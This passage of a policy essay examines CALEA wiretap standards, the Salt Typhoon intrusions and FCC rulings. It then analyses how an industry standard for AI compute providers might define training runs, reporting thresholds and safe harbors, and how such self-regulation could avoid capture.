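On May 15, 2007, the day after the deadline, the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration filed a deficiency petition against J-STD-025-B. They asked the FCC to open an expedited proceeding, find the standard deficient and set technical requirements by rule, according to the FCC's *Pleading Cycle Extended in the Matter of Petition for Expedited Rulemaking* (2007).

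The petition concerned packet data on cdma2000 wireless networks. *DoJ Files Deficiency Petition with FCC over J-STD-025B* (2007), a post on a lawful-interception blog, reports that the FBI raised several technical concerns while the standards bodies were writing the document in 2003. One was probably the dispute over the higher layers of each packet, which the FCC described in 2004. TIA had answered then that the cdma2000 platform did not specify the call management equipment needed to make much of the information in those layers reasonably available.

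The FCC extended the comment deadline to July 25 and the reply deadline to September 25. ATIS, which had published the standard jointly with TIA, filed comments.

It is unclear whether the FCC ever ruled on the petition. If it did not, carriers could go on relying on J-STD-025-B despite any faults, because a pending petition does not suspend a standard. The police caused part of the delay by waiting more than three years after the standard's publication to file. Still, the FCC had relied on this correction process in 2006 when it left the definitions to industry.

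### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

The disputes over J-STD-025 were about what carriers had to be able to give the police. In September 2024, news reports revealed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government, had broken into American carriers. According to the FCC's *Order on Reconsideration* (2025), the group breached at least eight communications companies in an espionage campaign that reached dozens of countries.

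The FBI confirmed in April 2025 that the hackers had copied some information connected with court-ordered surveillance, but this doesn't show that they entered the networks through wiretap equipment. The FCC attributed the attacks to publicly known vulnerabilities and other avoidable weaknesses. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that CALEA caused the intrusions. But CALEA does require carriers to be able to run systems that hold the names of people under surveillance, and such systems are valuable to foreign spies.

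On January 16, 2025, four days before a change of administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. The ruling relied on section 105, which requires a carrier to ensure that nobody can start an interception at its switches without legal authority. tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025) explains that, under the ruling, carriers could breach the Act by failing to adopt certain cybersecurity practices. The FCC proposed detailed rules at the same time.

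The cable industry's association joined CTIA and USTelecom, the trade associations that had fought the punch list, in asking the FCC to reconsider. In November 2025 the agency rescinded the ruling and withdrew the proposed rules. It said its predecessors had used a law about wiretaps in one part of a network to dictate how carriers managed every part.

The FCC also called the ruling ineffective and preferred voluntary cooperation with carriers. Carriers had agreed to patch equipment faster, review who had access to their systems, cut unnecessary outbound connections and share more information about threats. The FCC's evidence for these commitments included a letter from the industry's lawyers. The measures are sensible, but a promise to patch faster is hard to enforce without a rule specifying how fast.

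Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented. Her *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) argued that the attack showed companies have few incentives to fix such weaknesses. According to GRC Report's *FCC Backs Away from Earlier Cybersecurity Mandate*, she also argued that CALEA lets the agency impose some cybersecurity requirements.

Both sides have a point about section 105. It concerns how an interception is activated inside a carrier's switching premises, and reading it as a duty to maintain every router in the network is a stretch. But if an outsider can switch on a wiretap, the carrier has not ensured that wiretaps are activated only under a lawful order, so even the narrower reading should require the carrier to protect the controls of its wiretap system. It is less clear that section 105 covers an intruder who only copies records of lawful police wiretaps.

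### Whose job was security?

Security was mostly a separate duty, because the safe harbor does not extend to section 105. The FCC has had its own rules under section 105 since 1999. They require carriers to have procedures for employees who carry out interceptions, to keep secure and accurate records, and to file their procedures with the agency. In 2006 the FCC gave the newly covered companies 90 days to meet the security rules but until May 2007 to build the surveillance capabilities.

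The separation is not complete, however, because section 103 itself requires carriers to protect communications that the police have no authority to intercept, as well as information about the government's surveillance. That information seems to include what the FBI says the hackers copied. But a carrier that followed J-STD-025 could argue that the safe harbor covers this duty too, because a court must find the carrier in compliance with all of section 103.

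The standard gives little help with this part of the duty, because it specifies only the connection to the police. Its check on what each agency receives protects customers by keeping the police from getting too much information, but the standard does not tell a carrier how to keep a foreign intruder out of the wiretap system. None of the 11 capabilities disputed before the FCC in 1999 dealt with that danger either.

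There is therefore little basis for saying that carriers ignored a security requirement in the standard. Some may have broken the FCC's separate security rules, but an intrusion alone does not prove it, because a company can have the procedures those rules require for its own employees and still leave a router unpatched.

At the start of 2026, section 105 and the older rules applied to carriers, but the broad duty the FCC had announced a year earlier did not. Some federal and state cybersecurity laws also applied. Carriers could follow voluntary guidance as well, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework. AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile have said that their practices align with that framework or include its main functions. TIA sells a security standard for communications suppliers, but following it does not give a carrier a safe harbor under CALEA.

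A police agency or privacy group that wanted stronger protection for wiretap systems could still file a deficiency petition against the surveillance standard. The petitioner would have to show that section 103's duty to protect information requires specific safeguards, and the FCC could add them only by cost-effective methods. Such a petition could not secure the rest of a carrier's network, because section 103 does not cover it.

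## What an industry standard for compute providers would have to define

CALEA gave TIA's engineers four duties to work from, but they still spent years arguing with the FBI over words such as "origin." Compute providers have no such list yet, so lawmakers would have to decide what the providers should do before anyone could write a technical standard for them.

### Four roles for a provider

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and the government. Developers train the most advanced models on tens of thousands of specialized chips, and many of them rent the chips from a few large companies. A government that wants to know who is training such a model can ask the developer, but then it depends on what the developer chooses to report. The provider has records of its own, so Heim and colleagues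 would give it four roles:

1. As a securer, it protects the models, data and code on its machines from theft and attack.
2. As a record keeper, it keeps information about who its customers are and how much computing they use.
3. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and whether their use matches what they have declared.
4. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off customers that break the rules.

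Banks already do much of this under the laws against money laundering. In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made a narrower proposal, which would have required compute providers to know their customers, as banks must, when those customers use very large amounts of computing power.

Record keeping is the closest of the four roles to what a telephone carrier does. Verifying and enforcing go beyond anything in CALEA. A carrier hands over what a court order covers, but it doesn't decide whether the customer is breaking the law, and it doesn't disconnect him. A wiretap also starts with an order aimed at a particular suspect, while a compute provider would check every large customer.

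### The Commerce Department's draft rule

Identity checks for cloud customers began as a measure against foreign hackers, who were renting American servers, attacking from them, and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. A January 2021 executive order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI called for providers to also report foreign customers who train large models. In January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), to carry out both orders.

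The draft covered American companies that rent out servers on which customers run their own software. Each company would have written its own program for collecting customers' names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and Internet addresses. It would have had to verify every foreign customer and any foreign individual who owned at least 25 percent of a customer or had substantial control over it. The bureau set minimum contents for these programs but let each company choose its methods, so two providers could comply while checking their customers quite differently.

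A provider would also have had 15 days to report any transaction that "could result" in a foreign customer training a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's identity, the expected dates of the training run, the chips used, the security of the trained model, and an estimate of the number of operations (single calculations, typically additions or multiplications).

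The duty to report depended on the provider's "knowledge," which the bureau defined to include awareness that a fact was highly probable. A provider could not avoid the duty by deliberately ignoring the facts, but the draft did not require it to search its customers' work.

The penalties were much heavier than CALEA's. Under CALEA, a carrier pays nothing until a court has ordered it to comply. The bureau could have fined a provider up to $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, so the maximum on a $100 million rental would have been $200 million. Willful violators also risked prison. A provider facing such penalties would value a safe harbor more than a telephone carrier did.

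The draft's exemption was weaker than CALEA's safe harbor. The Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider from the identity rules if it had a good enough program for deterring abuse. The Secretary would decide case by case, after consulting defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence officials, and could revoke an exemption at any time. Joining an industry consortium for detecting abuse, or voluntarily helping law enforcement, would count in a provider's favor. A provider that could lose its exemption may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request, so the arrangement risked overreach. No exemption covered the reports on training runs. The bureau asked the public whether any "safe harbor activities" could form the basis of an exemption program.

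The rule seems never to have become final. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The reports on training runs were based on the 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, according to Lu's law journal article *Compute Monitoring* (2025). The identity checks were based on the older order, from his first administration. In March 2026 the department withdrew a different draft rule, on AI chip exports, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

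Export controls fill little of the gap. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind a broad rule on AI exports. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* took this to mean that no American export control would then restrict renting computing power. But the department warned at the time that a company might need a license to use American chips or cloud services to train models for firms based in China, according to the research company Kharon.

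Published standards exist for some of the work. The bureau asked whether it should refer providers to the digital identity guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for identity checks. For security, Heim and colleagues point to FedRAMP, a federal program that sets requirements for cloud services according to how sensitive their use is. The bureau's draft required an estimate of the operations used in training runs but gave no method for making one. Heim and colleagues describe a procedure for recognizing large training runs, but they offer it as an example, not an agreed standard.

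### Which duties a standard can state

A duty is suited to a technical standard if two engineers with the same document and the same machine would agree on whether the machine complies. J-STD-025 passed this test for an ordinary telephone call, since anyone could place a call and see whether the right message arrived. The proposed duties of compute providers vary a great deal by this measure. The last column of the table mostly follows what Heim and colleagues found feasible in 2024:

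| Duty | What a standard could specify | A possible test | Ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Documents to collect and owners to trace | Try to open accounts with false papers | Yes, for a small number of large customers |
| Record usage | Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Compare the records with bills | Yes |
| Estimate operations | A formula and its assumptions | Run a job of known size | Yes, once there is an agreed formula |
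| Cut off an account | Who decides, and how fast | Hold a drill | Yes |
| Secure the machines | Access controls, updates and guards | Hire people to break in | Against ordinary attackers, but not the best-funded ones |
| Recognize a training run | Signs to look for, and a permitted error rate | Run a mixture of known jobs | In part |
| Check which data or safety tests a developer used | A way to prove it without showing the files | Submit a false claim | No |
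| Judge whether a model is dangerous | Nothing that experts agree on | None, without an agreed right answer | No |

Identity checks and usage records are good candidates for a standard because providers already need the information for billing. Usage records are more reliable, though. Heim and colleagues note that customers can fake many of their personal details but can hardly alter the provider's record of how many chips they used and for how long.

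Recognizing a training run is harder. Providers can look at how many chips are working together, how steadily they run, and how they exchange data. Software trained on these signs has distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy, but the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than a real data center's. Heim and colleagues also warn that a 5 percent error rate may be too high. If a provider handles 1,000 large jobs a year and ten are reportable, software that is wrong 5 percent of the time in each direction will flag nine or ten of the reportable jobs and about 50 others. A standard would have to set an acceptable number of mistaken reports, which is partly a political question.

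Nobody can yet write a similar test for whether a model is dangerous. A model built to find security holes in computer networks and a harmless model of the same size may need the same chips for the same number of days. Lu notes that some malicious models need little computing. The provider would also have to decide early, because the draft rule's 15 days could run out before training finished and anyone could test the model.

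Lu gives a legal reason for drawing the line in the same place. She distinguishes objective metrics, such as the amount of processing power used or the length of a run, from subjective assessments of what a model could do. Under the First Amendment, the government can generally make a company disclose commercial information that is purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. Usage metrics probably qualify, but an opinion on whether a customer's model could help hackers probably doesn't, so courts would apply stricter scrutiny to a rule that required one.

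Lu reaches a similar result under the Fourth Amendment. Usage records resemble the dialed numbers in *Smith v. Maryland*, and a customer's training data is more like the conversation. This is the distinction between call-identifying information and call content, and it may be easier to draw here, because a count of chips and hours reveals much less than the digits a caller enters when phoning his bank. Courts have not yet decided how far the Fourth Amendment protects encrypted data in the cloud, so her conclusions are predictions.

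Lu criticizes the Commerce Department's draft for making reports depend on a model's capabilities without saying who would determine them. The criticism is only partly fair. The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to publish technical conditions, and a model that met them would count as covered. The conditions might have included an amount of computing, which a provider could have checked without judging the model's capabilities. But the bureau also gave the example of a company that acquires "new insights about the model's capabilities" during training and so has reason to believe that the model has become reportable. That company would have to make the judgment about capabilities that Lu objects to.

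A standard could also change providers' legal position if it required them to monitor customers' work. Lu thinks the draft would not have made providers agents of the government, because they had to report only what they knew. A duty to monitor might make them agents, and their searches would then have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment. It is unclear how a court would treat monitoring that an industry standard requires and that helps a provider qualify for a safe harbor. Providers could refuse in theory, but few would risk penalties as large as those the bureau proposed.

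Lu acknowledges that limiting a standard to objective metrics has a drawback, because the things that are easy to measure may not matter most for safety. Compute providers following such a standard would tell the government which training runs are large, but someone else would have to find out which runs are dangerous.

### One training run at four providers

Even the objective part needs careful drafting. The 2023 order used a threshold of 10^26 operations. As an illustration, suppose a developer trains a model that needs exactly that many, on 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second:

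10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

If the developer rents all the chips from one company, that company can see from its billing records that the run has reached the threshold. The developer could also divide the work evenly among four companies, either at the same time or one after another:

| Arrangement | Chips at each provider | Time at each provider | Operations each provider sees |
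|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 100,000 | 29 days | 10^26 |
| Four providers at once | 25,000 | 29 days | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Four providers in turn | 100,000 | About 7 days | 2.5 × 10^25 |

In both divided arrangements, no provider sees more than a quarter of the run. All four could follow a threshold-based standard perfectly, and the government would receive no report.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers measure both the speed and the total amount of computing a customer rents. A standard might require a report on anyone who rents enough chips to reach 10^26 operations within 90 days, which takes about 32,000 chips at the speed assumed here. This rule would catch the developer who rents 100,000 chips from each of four providers in turn, but not the one who rents 25,000 from each of the four at once. Extending the period to 120 days lowers the threshold to about 24,000 chips and catches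 both. The developer could then add a fifth provider and rent 20,000 chips from each. Each stricter version of the rule would also cover more customers who have no plans for a large training run.

Splitting a run between providers is difficult in practice because chips working on one model must exchange data constantly, so developers normally put them in the same place. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving their buildings, and heavy, regular traffic between two providers would suggest a divided run.

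Heim and colleagues add that a new generation of models generally needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above today's largest models, a developer of the next generation would have to split the work among more than ten providers to stay under it at each one, and few companies have enough chips to rent out for a share that large. This argument is good for a run of 10^27 operations but much weaker for a run just over the threshold, which a developer could hide by splitting it between two providers.

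The surest remedy is to add up the computing a customer does across providers. Providers could share information with each other, but that raises problems of confidentiality and antitrust law. They could instead report to a government agency at a lower threshold, such as 10^25 operations, and identify each customer in the same way so that the agency could match the reports. A telephone carrier that passes a call to another network must let the police find out which one. A compute provider usually can't identify the other providers a customer is using, because the customer doesn't have to disclose them. A standard could require the customer to do so.

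The standard would also have to set the assumed speed of the chips. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 90 days if the chips run at 34 percent of their capacity. That is roughly 2.1 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, about half the speed assumed above. A provider using their figure would calculate that 100,000 chips had performed only about 5.4 × 10^25 operations in 29 days, and would not report the run even if it had hosted all of it. The difference could come from the chips or from how efficiently the customer uses them, which the provider may not know. If the standard let each provider choose the speed, a provider that wanted to protect a customer could assume a low one.

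### Narrow and broad definitions

TIA kept J-STD-025 narrow largely through its definitions, and the authors of a compute standard could do the same. Two terms would matter most. One is "training run." The other is whatever phrase limits providers to information they can reasonably get, which CALEA called "reasonably available." Here are a narrow and a broad draft of each, written for illustration:

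| Term | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | One continuous job, on one provider's machines, that creates a new model and uses at least 10^26 operations | All the computing that a customer and its affiliates use, at any provider, to create or improve a model, if the total reaches 10^26 operations |
| Reasonably available | Information that the provider already records in order to bill the customer | Information that the provider could get from its equipment, or with tools on the market, at a reasonable cost |

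The narrow definition of a training run is easy to apply but also easy to evade. It excludes the four-provider run. It also excludes a run at a single provider if the developer stops halfway, saves the model and continues in a second job the next morning. The definition leaves out the experiments before a large run and the refinement after it, even though refinement can change what a model can do.

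The broad definition closes these gaps but creates a duty that no provider can fulfill alone, because it doesn't know what its customers do elsewhere. It may also cover a small update to a model that had already passed the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's draft was broader still. It defined a training run as any use of computing power to teach an AI model from data, which would include a student's homework. Only the separate definition of a large model limited the reporting duty.

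Under the narrow definition of available information, a provider would report how many chips a customer used and for how long. This is enough for a rough count of operations, but it may not show whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one for the public. The broad definition would add the power the machines draw, the traffic between them and perhaps the activity of each chip. Heim and colleagues found that providers already collect most of this to keep their machines working. But "at a reasonable cost" is as vague as the FCC's condition that carriers not be "unduly burdened," and it doesn't clearly rule out customers' own files, so drafters who wanted to exclude those files would have to do so explicitly.

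The choice of definitions would probably divide the parties much as it did in telephony:

- Most providers would want both narrow definitions. They would save money and could keep their promises not to look at customers' work. Lu describes such promises at Amazon, Microsoft and Google.
- Developers would also favor narrow definitions, to protect trade secrets and avoid delays.
- The government would want both broad ones, for the reason the FBI wanted the punch list. It can't be sure in advance which information it will need.
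- Privacy groups would care most about keeping the definition of available information narrow. They might accept a broad definition of a training run if providers reported only totals.

A large provider that already had good monitoring tools might disagree with other providers and support a broad definition of available information that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. This would also be capture, even though the standard would look strict.

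A workable compromise might count everything a customer does toward the same model at one provider over a year, plus any use of other providers that the customer declares. The customer would be responsible for a false declaration. "Available information" would mean what the provider records for billing or for operating its machines, but not the contents of customers' files. Engineers could test a provider against these definitions. A customer could still lie, but the provider's traffic records might give the government a reason to investigate.

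### What telephony had that compute lacks

CALEA's arrangement had several advantages that had little to do with the wording of section 107. Compute providers share only some of them:

| Condition | In telephony | For compute providers |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed baseline of existing ability | Police had tapped telephones for decades | Absent |
| A mature standards body | TIA had balloting procedures and engineers from the main companies | Partly present |
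| An expert government customer | The FBI had its own list of requirements and a unit to work with industry | Partly present |
| Slow-changing equipment | A few manufacturers made switches that carriers kept for years | Absent |

The most serious difference is probably that there is no baseline for compute. In the dispute over J-STD-025, both sides could argue from what an agent with a wiretap used to hear. The government has never routinely known who is training AI models, so nobody can call a standard too weak or too strong by comparing it with what the government used to receive. Providers' billing records are a partial substitute, since they show what companies can already report, but they don't establish what the government ought to receive. A legislature would have to set the minimum and maximum that a standard could require, preferably by listing the items of information.

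Finding a standards body would be less of a problem, because established organizations already write rules for AI and for cloud security. They would need a clear assignment like TIA's, which was to specify the connection between carriers and the police. The closest equivalent for compute providers would be to specify a standard report to a government agency, with an agreed way of counting operations.

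The government's expertise is harder to assess. The Commerce Department already deals with the AI chip industry through its export controls, but in 2024 it was still asking the public what providers should report about training runs and which warning signs should create a presumption that a customer was training a covered model. The FBI, by contrast, knew what it needed wiretaps for. A government that is unsure of its needs is less likely to overwhelm a standards body, as the FBI did, and more likely to accept whatever industry offers. The other open conditions are how far encryption limits what a provider can check, whether the rules apply to companies that train models on their own machines, and whether Congress has given any agency enough authority.

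A good drafter can do more about equipment than about the other conditions. Telephone switches changed little in the almost three years TIA took to produce J-STD-025. In three years, AI developers may change both their chips and their training methods, which would also change the patterns that distinguish a training run from other work. Heim and colleagues expect that methods of recognizing training runs will need regular updates. A compute standard could put the lasting duties, such as identifying customers and recording chips and hours, in its main text, and the technical signs of a training run in an annex revised every few months. TIA took a similar approach when it wrote its packet standard for networks instead of fast-changing services.

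The Commerce Department planned to update its technical conditions through interpretive rules, which federal agencies can generally issue without public comment. A standards body that made frequent revisions to its annex just as quickly would give outsiders very little time to object.

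## How industry-written AI rules can be kept from capture and overreach

No law yet assigns an industry body to write oversight rules for compute providers. The nearest models are the European Union's technical standards for AI, the American system for regulating stockbrokers, and a Senate bill, S.5061, that would give the technical work to a government board. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises, regulates stockbrokers, and several AI companies want to copy this arrangement.

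| | CALEA | EU AI Act | FINRA | S.5061 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | An industry association or standards body | Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC | FINRA | A board based at NIST |
| Who votes | Whoever the body's own rules allow | National standards bodies | FINRA's board, with 12 public and 10 industry governors | The board |
| What compliance does | A court must find the carrier in compliance | Regulators presume that the company complies | Avoids penalties, because the rules are mandatory | Avoids fines, but gives no safe harbor |
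| Who may object | Anyone | An EU country or the European Parliament | Anyone may comment before the SEC approves a rule | The bill has no process for disputed test results |
| Who can override | The FCC, if it finds a deficiency | The European Commission | The SEC | A public body already does the drafting |

### Europe's harmonised standards

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for general-purpose models. Like CALEA, it leaves most of the technical detail to standards bodies. The European Commission asks two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a "harmonised standard", checks the result, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then gets a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements the standard covers.

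This protection is weaker than CALEA's safe harbor. It starts only when the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard, while J-STD-025 protected carriers before any agency had looked at it. A European regulator can also try to prove that a system that meets the standard still breaks the law.

The right to object is much narrower in Europe. An EU country or the European Parliament can tell the Commission that a standard falls short, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the standard's reference. A privacy group has to persuade one of them to act, whereas CDT could file its own petition against J-STD-025.

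The Commission can also write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption. It may do so if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, deliver standards that don't fit the request, or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. This is a stronger backstop than the FCC's because the Commission doesn't have to wait for a petition.

A strong backstop did not produce standards on time, however. The standards bodies missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they allowed themselves to publish delayed drafts after one successful vote instead of two. TIA had also changed its voting procedure to get J-STD-025 published, but because of opposition rather than delay. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for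 others. The FCC made the opposite choice in 2006, when it held broadband companies to a deadline whether or not they had a standard. Postponement is easier on small companies, but it lets slow drafting delay the law, and the companies doing the drafting may not object to that delay.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members on the European committee in January 2025. More than half worked for companies or consultancies, and about 9 percent represented civil society. These figures do not prove capture, because the national standards bodies cast the formal votes and engineers do not always share their employers' views. But most of the debate over a technical text takes place before the vote, and few of the participants represent the public.

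### How the SEC supervises FINRA

FINRA writes rules for stockbrokers and enforces them by investigating, fining and expelling members. Most brokers can't do business without belonging to FINRA, as the Cato Institute (2026) points out, whereas a carrier could ignore J-STD-025 and comply with CALEA in another way.

Its power over brokers is greater than TIA's was over carriers, and so is the government's power over FINRA. Under the Securities Exchange Act, a new rule normally goes through these steps:

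1. FINRA files the proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it and invites comments.
2. The SEC has 45 days, or up to 90 if it needs longer, to approve the rule or open proceedings on whether to reject it.
3. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 at the most.
4. If it misses these deadlines, the rule counts as approved.

Some routine rules take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

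The SEC must approve a rule that is consistent with the securities laws, even if it would prefer a different one. It can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" existing rules. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, says the SEC rarely uses this power.

Congress widened the SEC's authority in 1975, after experience had exposed gaps in the industry's self-regulation. The Cato Institute calls this a gradual migration of authority from the private body to the agency, and thinks some of it was justified. A legislature that copied FINRA for AI should probably expect the same shift, so it would do better to set the agency's limits at the start.

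### The AI companies' proposal

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization," or FARO. Industry would pay for it, and a federal agency would supervise it and could veto its rules. Its board would combine independent directors and industry representatives. The FARO would set safety and security standards for the most advanced models and check that companies had followed them before releasing a model in the United States.

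Companies would join by developing a frontier model. Google considers a count of operations a poor measure of risk, but it would start with the threshold of 10^26 operations and later replace it with tests of whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Duties that depend on judging a model's capabilities would therefore replace the ones that engineers find easiest to specify.

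In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, added a timetable in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. At first, companies would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

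The idea quickly attracted support. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised his recommendations, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan under which the new body would report to the SEC. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a critic of the idea, says Senator Dave McCormick also supported it.

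Those who praised the plan disagreed about who should have final authority. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a federal agency that could block model releases from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a US-led international body that would certify countries as well as companies.

Some critics fear capture, in which a self-regulatory body for AI would protect the largest companies because they already have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated certification process. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulation but not as a substitute for public oversight. Opponents of FINRA itself make a complaint closer to overreach, since they object to private bodies exercising public power at all. They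 have called such bodies an "administrative state inside the administrative state," according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), which nevertheless supported one for AI.

By August the Trump administration had drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organization, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had not moved forward. 李 reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

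OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decided to create a standards body on their own. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body, which they plan to call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would have no government oversight and might open by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would write rules for reporting safety incidents, support outside testing of models before release, and accredit auditors. As of September, its founders had not decided who could join or whether it would run tests itself, and they did not expect the first evaluations to include Meta or most developers of open models.

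Thomas lists three essential features of a supervised self-regulator: mandatory membership, industry funding and an agency that can direct or veto what the self-regulator does. As planned, the new body has industry funding at most, so news reports overstate the likeness when they describe it as modeled on FINRA. It would be a private group writing standards that have no legal effect, as TIA would have been without CALEA.

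The standards could later gain legal force. If Congress copied section 107 and protected anyone who met a publicly available industry standard, the three companies would already have one, and companies outside the group would have had little say in it. Thomas sees the early members' influence as an incentive to take part. It is also a reason for Congress to set voting rules for a standards body before giving its standards legal force.

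### S.5061 and private certification

Senator Mark Warner's S.5061, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026, leaves industry out of the formal drafting. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board based at NIST would design and periodically reassess the tests that determine which models are covered. The bill would cover models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public safety.

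The developer would have to register the model publicly and give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it at least 21 days before release. The fine for refusing would be at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The NSA would only offer guidance, and the developer would not need its approval or have to fix anything the tests revealed.

This design avoids capture through the drafting committee, and limits overreach by giving the government information but no veto. Its weakness is that it provides no way to dispute a result. Neither a developer that thinks the board has misclassified its model nor an outsider who thinks the tests miss something can file the equivalent of a deficiency petition. King & Spalding thought in July that the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

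A California bill, SB 813, came closer to CALEA's method. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state's attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers some protection against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage caused by a model. It would have been voluntary, as following J-STD-025 is for carriers.

CALEA's safe harbor concerns whether a carrier has met a duty to the government, while a certificate under SB 813 would have affected what an injured person could recover. If the certifier's standard was too low, the victim would bear part of the loss. Competing certifiers also have a reason to be lenient, because a developer can take its business to whichever has the weakest requirements. The attorney general's control over who may certify is a check on this only if his office can distinguish lenient certifiers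 from efficient ones.

Other bills use private auditors without a safe harbor. Illinois will require large developers to have auditors check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Under a federal bill known as GAAIA, auditors would also judge whether a company's precautions were good enough, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license these auditors. At the time of the article, the bill's text did not require companies to follow the auditors' advice.

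### Which of these reach compute providers

Almost all of these arrangements target companies that build or supply AI. The EU's AI Act puts its duties mainly on those that develop, sell or use AI systems, so a company that only rents out computers has few duties under it, if any. Google's FARO would admit companies because they had developed a frontier model. S.5061 and SB 813 also apply to models and the companies behind them.

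Thomas would have compute providers pay the fee that funds the regulator and pass it on to their customers. The law would also forbid cloud companies to offer foreign models that the regulator had not certified. Neither measure would require providers to identify customers or report large training runs. The ban would still be simple to state in a standard, because a provider can check a list of certified models without judging the models itself.

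A companion to Warner's bill, S.5054, does cover data centers themselves. It would require any that need 25 megawatts or more of power to disclose their electricity and water use, whether or not they run AI. The government would learn how large a site is but not who is using it.

A legislature that wanted compute providers to keep records and report training runs would therefore have to write a new mandate. Extending the FARO to cover compute providers would be a mistake unless its membership changed. A provider that built no frontier model would have to follow rules it could not vote on, while its largest rivals, which build such models, would be voting members.

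### When the record keeper is also a competitor

Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest compute providers, and all three build AI models. They also own parts of companies that rent machines from them. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after it reorganized in October 2025, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

Telephone carriers had a simpler conflict of interest than large compute providers do. They wanted J-STD-025 to be cheap to follow, but they had no financial stake in the people under surveillance and did not compete with them. A large compute provider may own shares in one customer and compete with another, so it may want a lenient rule for the first and a strict rule for the second.

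Suppose a provider trains its own models, owns 15 percent of developer A, and also rents chips to developer B, which competes with both. The standard requires providers to report large training runs by "customers." Read literally, "customers" excludes the provider's own training, which may be the largest run in its data centers. A report about A could delay a model that the provider profits from, so the provider has a reason to estimate A's computing operations on the low side. To report on B, the provider's staff must record the size and timing of B's next model, which the provider's own AI division would want to know.

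Drafters can address some of this in the standard itself. It should cover a provider's own training on the same terms as a customer's, and require providers to separate the staff who prepare reports from those who build models. Reports should go to a government agency, not to a standards body whose members compete with those being reported on. An auditor could test compliance by running the same job through a customer account and an internal one.

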